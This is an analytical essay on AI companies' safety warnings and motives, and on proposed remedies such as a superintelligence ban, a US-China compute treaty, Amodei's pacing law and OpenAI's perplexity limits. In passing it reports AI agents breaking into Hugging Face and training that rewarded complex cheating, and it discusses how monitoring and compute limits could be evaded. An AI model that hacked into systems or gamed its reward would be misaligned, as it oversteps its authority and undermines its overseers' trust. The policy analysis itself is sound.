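Regulatory capture means that rules end up benefiting the companies they are supposed to restrain. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He has since blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Axios reported that he also described Amodei's November 2026 plan for legislation as regulatory capture.

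Regulatory capture can work through fixed costs, which are a heavier burden on small companies than on large ones. A $20 million safety audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 40% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small companies. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

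Karpf is more concerned about competition among the large companies. He says Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would cost Anthropic little and its rivals more. That is true, but it doesn't reveal Amodei's motive. A company that pays for a safety measure its rivals skip is at a disadvantage, so even a perfectly public-spirited company would want a law that made its rivals pay for the measure too.

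Anthropic's motives are easier to judge from a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October 2026. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates were furious because they thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a company "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab" that suddenly had to defend itself.

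Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the draft put the company's earlier proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wanted. He added that some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people read a circulated bill as a request, so offering weak terms suggests that the company would accept them.

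The draft is poor evidence for Sacks's theory, because a company trying to shut out rivals with strict rules would not make it harder for the government to block a model. The draft looks more like ordinary lobbying by a company that wants regulation it finds acceptable.

The companies have also taken different sides on state bills. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for the largest models and made developers liable for catastrophes. Musk supported it. Anthropic obtained amendments that weakened the bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. More recently, Anthropic split from Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months (The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*).

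Altman's position has changed the most. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later, under a president hostile to regulation, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By September 2026 he was asking for rules again. He may have changed his mind as the evidence changed, but his requests have also shifted with the political climate.

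Sacks is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists often invest in young AI companies that would gain from having no rules. His argument therefore deserves the same scrutiny, but this is not a reason to dismiss it.

### Trust that conduct does not earn

Karpf thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but complains that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

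Karpf therefore distrusts Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because governments require it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the companies did, the evaluators might be lenient, as the auditor Arthur Andersen was with Enron. If the evaluators earned a fifth of what the employees beside them earned, they would eventually apply for jobs at the companies.

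This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluation. Karpf also says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. That is less fair, because Amodei has called for binding rules and would eventually make outside evaluation mandatory.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They say the company uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, even though it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

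The signers otherwise disagree widely about AI. Soares, who expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dietterich also signed, though he had refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought its questions favoured the doomers. They could agree because the text does not say how dangerous AI is. Signers could object to the racing because they think the danger is real, or to the branding because they think it is exaggerated.

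The signatures are good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but they do not show that it is less safe than OpenAI, Google or SpaceXAI. The organisers say they singled it out because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". A rival that promised less about safety would avoid this criticism even if it were no safer.

### Whether the warnings came before the money

Someone who gave the same warning before they had an AI company probably did not invent it to promote the company. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence a grave threat ten months before OpenAI was founded, and Musk was warning about AI in 2014. In 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic, Amodei wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Christiano and others. They examined how a badly chosen objective could lead an AI system to do harm. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a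 vase because going around it would take longer. They deliberately avoided extreme scenarios, so the paper shows that Amodei was interested in the problem early, but not that he already feared a catastrophe.

Suleyman's record fits the commercial explanation better. He dismissed existential risk as a distraction in 2023, and began to stress the problem of containing superintelligence when he launched a team to build it. He may also have changed his view because he learned more in between.

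Altman's 2015 warning does not rule out later exaggeration. He could have believed in the danger then and still have chosen to emphasise it in 2023 and 2026 because doing so suited OpenAI.

### What the warnings have cost

Unlike endorsing a slowdown, pausing development or postponing a stock market listing can cost a company a lot of money. OpenAI took more of these costly steps than Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026. It paused some of its frontier training, said in late September that it had held back a more powerful model, and put off its listing. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing, which raised about $81 billion and valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion after one day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

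Outsiders can't tell how much of OpenAI's restraint was voluntary. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it had to repair its security whatever its leaders believed, and a company might postpone a stock market listing because investors are nervous. Both companies also released new models in September, the same month their leaders called for a slower pace.

Anthropic has accepted smaller costs, such as the cost of running biological weapons filters that some competitors do not use. It can also defend the listing with Amodei's theory that a careful company has to stay among the leading AI developers, which takes a lot of money. But that theory would justify almost any profitable decision, so it is not evidence that Anthropic put safety first.

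### Whether the companies kept their promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Seven months later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

The change fits what Amodei believed at the time. In the two-company race described earlier, a company that promises to slow down whatever its rival does gets the worst result if the rival speeds up. According to 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), Amodei recently told CNN that the wrong people would end up controlling the technology if Anthropic moved too slowly. A promise to slow down if others do makes more sense, provided outsiders can check it.

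However, rivals were racing in 2023 too, and Anthropic made the promise anyway. Staff and customers may have chosen the company partly because of it. If Anthropic gives up a commitment as its models approach the point where keeping it would hurt the company, people will have less reason to rely on its next one.

OpenAI has made similar changes. In April 2025, it said it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In 2023, it had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligence. The team broke up in May 2024 after its leaders left, and one of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

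In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A reorganisation doesn't necessarily mean the work has stopped. It would matter more if nobody responsible for that work could still delay a release.

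Google and xAI made fewer such promises, but they have not been especially cautious either. In 2025, each released a leading model weeks before publishing a safety report on it.

### What staff say

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who helped train models, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before. He accused both of caring more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. He thought their safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

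Coxon accused Anthropic of racing because it believes it is the only responsible lab (Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*). A week later, he said that Anthropic had largely started the recent race towards self-improvement, and that OpenAI had dropped projects such as its video generator Sora to keep up. He also thought Anthropic's leaders distrusted the Chinese and American governments too much to believe negotiation could work.

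Neither company responded immediately to the Associated Press. But Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best".

Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he quit Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might benefit from a scandal at Anthropic, but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly and wanted a pause that would probably hurt both.

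His account is better evidence of pressure inside the industry than of misconduct at Anthropic. He spent only four months at Anthropic and the rest of the three years at OpenAI, although Fortune's headline suggests he spent all three at Anthropic. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

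Later that month, Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, released video statements from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the developers were racing "kind of blindfolded". Staff said their fears were sincere and their companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution.

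These statements are good evidence that some people inside the companies have this fear and that publicists didn't simply invent it. They don't show how common the fear is, because Palisade sought out worried people. The employees' open letter of July 2026, which has more than 1,100 signatures, is better evidence of how many are worried, though signers don't necessarily share Nanda's estimate.

### The incentives of those who warn

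Employees with shares have a reason to keep quiet about anything that might lower the shares' value. Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic asks job candidates a blunt question about money because Amodei fears that some people join for the wrong reasons. A warning from an employee who speaks out despite this financial incentive deserves more weight than the same warning from a chief executive who is free to choose what to publicise.

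But safety researchers have an incentive too. Nanda and Hubinger have built careers on the idea that advanced AI may be dangerous, and their work would matter less if it were not. They probably chose those careers because they were already worried, so their concern is sincere, but it is not independent evidence. When colleagues have read the same essays and talked to one another for years, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views separately.

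People who leave can gain attention, a new career, or revenge on a former employer. Coxon got attention, but someone who wanted to profit from criticising Anthropic could have waited two months for the shares.

Campaign groups need donations and publicity, and both are easier to get when people are frightened. The Center for AI Safety released its statement the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, which was at least as well timed as Amodei's essay. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, though for a salary of one dollar. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who now runs another AI company, signed the statement. None of this shows that the statement is wrong about Anthropic's pledges, and anyone can check what it says about them.

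### What people without a stake believe

Commercial interest cannot be the main source of the fear of superintelligence, though it may affect how strongly companies express it. Turing and Wiener worried about losing control of machines decades before anyone could invest in an AI company. Bengio now runs a non-profit, and Hinton left Google before he became one of the best-known people warning about it. In the AI Impacts survey, the typical researcher put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 5%.

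Many of these outsiders agree that superintelligence is dangerous but reject the companies' view that a careful company should therefore hurry to build it. The companies profit from acting on that view, so it deserves more suspicion than the warning itself.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and now leads research at a non-profit, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much of their problem is coordination. "If you're doing a very dangerous thing," he said, "you should just slow down."

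## Whether to prohibit superintelligence, slow down or carry on

Irving recommends slowing down, but other worried people propose different remedies. Hinton, Bengio and Russell have called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists know how to control it. Amodei's estimates of the danger are about as high as Hinton's, yet he rejects even a pause and wants developers to keep advancing at a controlled pace. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the United States can't pause.

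So a person's preferred remedy depends at least as much on whether they think a limit would work as on their p(doom). Whether it would work depends on what would trigger it, who would check compliance, what would happen if a country broke it, and what would end it.

### A ban with two conditions

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for building it. Hardin quotes Russell as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

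Russell is partly right, because the statement puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the law does with a new drug. But a drug company knows what kind of trial it has to run. Nobody has yet designed a trial that would show a superintelligence to be safe, so the proposal is a ban in practice until somebody does.

The statement also doesn't define "consensus". If consensus means near-unanimity, a small group of doubters could keep the ban in place forever. If a government may decide when scientists agree, it could appoint a panel that shares its view.

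In the institute's US poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the present unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from the 5% that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because the other 95% would include people who want modest regulation and people with no opinion. The 64% is a better guide to public opinion, and it is still a clear majority.

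The signers have little in common politically. They include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; a former president of Ireland; and the Pope's adviser on AI. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg did not sign. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed the 2023 sentence about extinction, which committed them to no specific action.

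The campaign would still allow AI tools that solve particular problems in health, energy or education. But it is difficult to tell in advance whether a new model will be superintelligent, because people define superintelligence by what it can do, and a developer learns what a model can do only after training it. A law therefore needs a criterion that an inspector can measure before training.

### A treaty to enforce the ban

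Scher and colleagues proposed such a measure in November 2025, in a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead. They would limit the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

- Nobody could carry out a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and could use only approved methods.
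- Smaller runs would need no permission.

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale.

Inspectors would enforce the limits by monitoring AI chips, which are expensive and which few factories can make. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informers and surprise inspections. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a monitored site.

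Roughly calculated, a hidden cluster of the 16 H100s allowed could break the monitoring rule in about a week, by reaching the 10²² threshold, but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ and break the outright ban. This assumes that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

Controlling chips is not enough, however, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations, which requires no permission, would produce a model as good as one trained at the 10²⁴ limit today. They would therefore ban research that advances general AI, and check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands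 or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

Restricting research is the most objectionable part of the plan, since governments would tell scientists which ideas they may not explore. Scher and colleagues agree that such restrictions are "normally a bad idea". They answer the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might control an obedient superintelligence built by a private company.

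If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. The restrictions might end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed on methods that would work for a superintelligence, and governments had strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government currently has the political will for such an agreement, and they propose building up to it in stages. The lack of political will is the plan's main weakness today, but delay worsens another: the plan controls training, so it works best if it starts before anyone has trained a dangerous model. They warn that once AI can do much of the work of developing AI, governments would also have to control how people run existing models, which would be more intrusive.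 By August 2026, AI was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. Controls on training might have been enough in 2025, but a treaty may already need controls on running models too, and nobody has drafted those.

### The means to slow down

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies made a much smaller request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let people "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The 1,171 signers include Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

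The signers wrote that the world "may need the option to buy time", and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to use that option alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down, so someone who thinks AI is developing at about the right speed could sign. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for buying time without waiting for the government.

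The request doesn't commit anyone to a major sacrifice, so the signatures are weak evidence of how many employees would accept a real slowdown. But the tools would be valuable, because nobody could enforce Scher and colleagues' treaty, or even a milder limit, without a reliable way to check what a data centre is doing.

The employees asked for an international effort. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the *AI 2027* forecasters at the AI Futures Project, suggests that it may be better to start with domestic regulation, and Amodei's proposals mostly follow that order.

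### Amodei's five principles

In September, Amodei explained that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. It means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. In November he proposed a law with five parts, which Stanton (2026) sets out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

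1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed organisations test models for dangers such as loss of control. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders work inside every frontier company with "roughly employee-like access".
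4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much more capable model has to wait before it can help to build its successors.
5. **Pacing.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei is asking for more here than Anthropic did in the draft bill that leaked in October, which would have required the government to get a court's agreement to block a model. He also wants the law to cover models that companies never release, which is essential if the most dangerous period comes while a developer is using a model in its own laboratory.

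The most original idea is the waiting period, which Amodei suggests could be perhaps 60 to 90 days. This would make little difference if a new generation of models took a year to build, since the previous generation could continue the research in the meantime. But if AI could build its own successor in a week, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait only four. The rule is sensibly designed, because it restrains an intelligence explosion much more than ordinary progress. However, it doesn't limit how much better each generation can be, and somebody has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable than the last.

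Anthropic already waits 14 days before using each new model for such research, which would allow up to 26 generations a year. It has also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Both steps are voluntary, and Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company that defects can put everyone at risk.

#### What the lead over China allows

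Amodei's proposed law would not bind China. He would keep China behind by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, cutting off its remote access to data centres, protecting models from theft, and cracking down on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model.

This amounts to using the American lead as extra time for safety work. Suppose the lead is six months, and American developers slow to two-thirds of their present speed while Chinese developers keep theirs. The lead then lasts 18 months, in which the Americans make 12 months' worth of progress, so they gain six months for safety work. If they stopped completely, they would gain the same six months all at once. If they slowed to two-thirds and export controls held Chinese developers to 80% of their present speed, the lead would last 45 months and the Americans would gain 15. The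 theft of one leading model could erase the whole lead overnight, which is why Amodei puts so much weight on security.

This plan aims to hold China back as a competitor, whereas the treaty would make it a partner with inspectors in American data centres. Amodei wants to coordinate with China eventually, "to the extent this is possible". But the harder the United States tries to hold China back, the less reason China has to trust an American offer of joint limits.

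### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

On the day Stanton's article appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They think it is essential to keep building smarter AI, but want developers to agree on limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence becomes. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

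Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They did say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. AISI has found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so that limit might have to be close to what the best models can already do.

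#### Perplexity

OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Researchers take a passage the model has not seen before, record the probability it gave to the actual next token at each point, and divide 1 by the geometric mean of these probabilities.

If a model gives the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. This is the same uncertainty, on average, as choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Because lower perplexity is better, a limit would forbid developers to go below a certain score.

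Perplexity has two advantages. It has improved steadily for years while AI has outgrown one benchmark after another, and it can show a change of pace early. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) studied the figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. They found that pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Reaching a limit 0.1 below the current loss would take four and a half years at the old rate but less than eight months at the new one. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text, so the size of the acceleration is uncertain.

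Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures, called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he thinks perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. It is also easy to game, and a limit on it would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning.

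Perplexity can miss large differences in capability, as OpenAI's own models show. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. If governments had frozen perplexity at GPT-4's level in 2023, developers could still have made most of the progress of the next two and a half years.

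Kaplan's most worrying objection is about incentives. Christiano fears that reinforcement learning will teach agents to pursue reward at people's expense, and OpenAI found that its training had rewarded complex cheating before the Hugging Face break-in. A limit that encouraged more reinforcement learning could make models less trustworthy, as well as less capable than they would otherwise have been.

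A developer could game the measure by making its model give one token a probability of zero. In the three-token example, a zero for the last token makes the product zero and the perplexity infinite, however good the model is otherwise. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and so has infinite perplexity on ordinary text. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Even honest companies can get different scores for the same ability. If a developer splits the passage into six tokens instead of three, and its model still gives the whole passage a probability of 1/64, the perplexity falls from 4 to 2.

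Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them while the limit was in force, so capability could jump when it was lifted or broken. They think current base models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems without breaking the limit.

They nevertheless conclude that an imperfect limit would be better than none, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would give people some time and companies could improve it later. That seems right as long as perplexity is one measure among several. Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so Kaplan's objections are mostly reasons to specify the others. But it is hard to see how perplexity could measure a model's capability relative to people,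 which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. As Yudkowsky remarked about OpenAI's graph, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

### The case for carrying on

Some people want to carry on because they think the danger is small or far off. But Bessent's argument applies even if the danger is real. If China will not pause, an American pause only changes who builds superintelligence first. Delay also postpones cures and economic growth, which Amodei and Hassabis value highly.

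Events in autumn 2026 provide a little evidence against the prediction about China. After a summit in September, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, Trump said he and President Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen on the need for "joint guardrails", and the Chinese government said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this.

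These commitments are very limited. Trump gave no details of the guardrails, and neither government announced a cap on training or a right to inspect the other's data centres. But arms control has often begun this way. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and reached their first agreement limiting long-range missiles nine years later, in 1972. The worry is that AI may advance too quickly to allow that much time.

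Bessent's argument can also be self-fulfilling. If each government refuses to consider limits because it is sure the other would refuse, neither finds out whether it was right, and both end up in the worst part of the race described earlier. The argument counts against a long pause without an agreement, but not against offering China one.

The argument about benefits depends on how many of them require superintelligence. Supporters of the 2025 statement think specialised tools could provide most of what people want from AI. They may be too optimistic, since a system that can cure most diseases may need the broad scientific ability that makes AI dangerous. But a ban on superintelligence would not take away the medical tools that already exist, so people would lose less than if they gave up AI altogether.

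The US government sponsored the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. Binding rules are less certain, even with Democrats taking control of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans have seen how their inaction hurt them and may cooperate.

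### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | What triggers the limit | Who checks | If a country defects | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Draft treaty | Large training runs and banned research | Coalition inspectors and national intelligence agencies | Sanctions, then disruption | Proven alignment methods and controls on misuse |
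| Amodei's law | A new frontier model, or capabilities rising too fast | Embedded evaluators, licensed testers and government | Export controls and tighter security | A change in the law |
| OpenAI's limits | An agreed level of capability | Not specified | Not specified | Adequate safeguards at each level |
| Carrying on | No general limit | Mostly the developers | There is no agreement to break | Not applicable |

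The treaty has the most complete answers, but they would work best against small countries. If a minor power started a secret project, the United States and China together could probably stop it. If either of them defected, sanctions might do little, and attacking the data centres of a nuclear power could start a war. Each would be deterred mainly by knowing that the other would start training again too. Because the treaty leaves existing chips in place, either country could resume quickly. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and factories, which might force a defector to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but chose the milder version to preserve the uses of today's AI.

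Amodei's law is easier to pass and enforce because it needs only one government, but that government can slow its companies only while they keep their lead. OpenAI's limits could in principle cover every country, but with no one to check compliance and no penalty for breaking them, they are closer to a statement of intent than a policy.

The remedies are also likely to fail in different ways. A ban that lifts only when experts agree might make people wait decades for something they could have built safely. A limit that companies can help to loosen is more likely to end too soon, because they will be most eager to call their safeguards adequate when a rival is about to overtake them. Anyone who thinks the worst outcome is permanent should, within reason, prefer the risk of waiting too long.

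### What a person has to believe

People who are equally afraid of catastrophe can choose different remedies because they disagree about how likely each remedy is to backfire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three people agree the risk of catastrophe is 10% if nothing changes and 6% with a slowdown. They also agree that a treaty would cut the risk to 2% if it held, but that the risk would be 14% if the treaty collapsed and countries rushed to use everything they had held back. The treaty is then better than the slowdown only if it has more than a two-in-three chance of holding. But a slowdown might also let a more reckless country take the lead, which would make the risk 20%. If the chance of that is above 29%, carrying on is better than slowing down.

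Amodei's main factual disagreement with Scher and colleagues is over how long alignment will take. He thinks an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk, but they think even five years might not be enough. If Scher and colleagues are right, slowing down without an agreement would only postpone the disaster.

Researchers could study today's models just as well during a pause, so Amodei's enthusiasm for studying them is not by itself a reason to prefer pacing. His case against stopping depends on his beliefs about China, the benefits of AI, and whether anyone can build it safely. Someone who shared his view of alignment but trusted inspectors to find a secret Chinese data centre could reasonably want to stop for two years.

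People also disagree about how much warning they will get before AI becomes dangerous. Some expect dangerous abilities to appear gradually, so they can set limits in steps and tighten them after each bad surprise. Others expect a sudden jump and want the limit well below the dangerous level, which is why Scher and colleagues set theirs below the level of existing models.

Governments could test whether inspectors could detect violations of a limit on AI training before anyone agrees to one. They could ask a few companies to hide a training run that the limit would forbid in a working data centre, and see how often inspectors found it. If inspectors nearly always found the run, it would be harder to argue that no agreement with China could be enforced. If they usually missed it, supporters of a treaty would have to find a better method or accept that the treaty would rest on trust.
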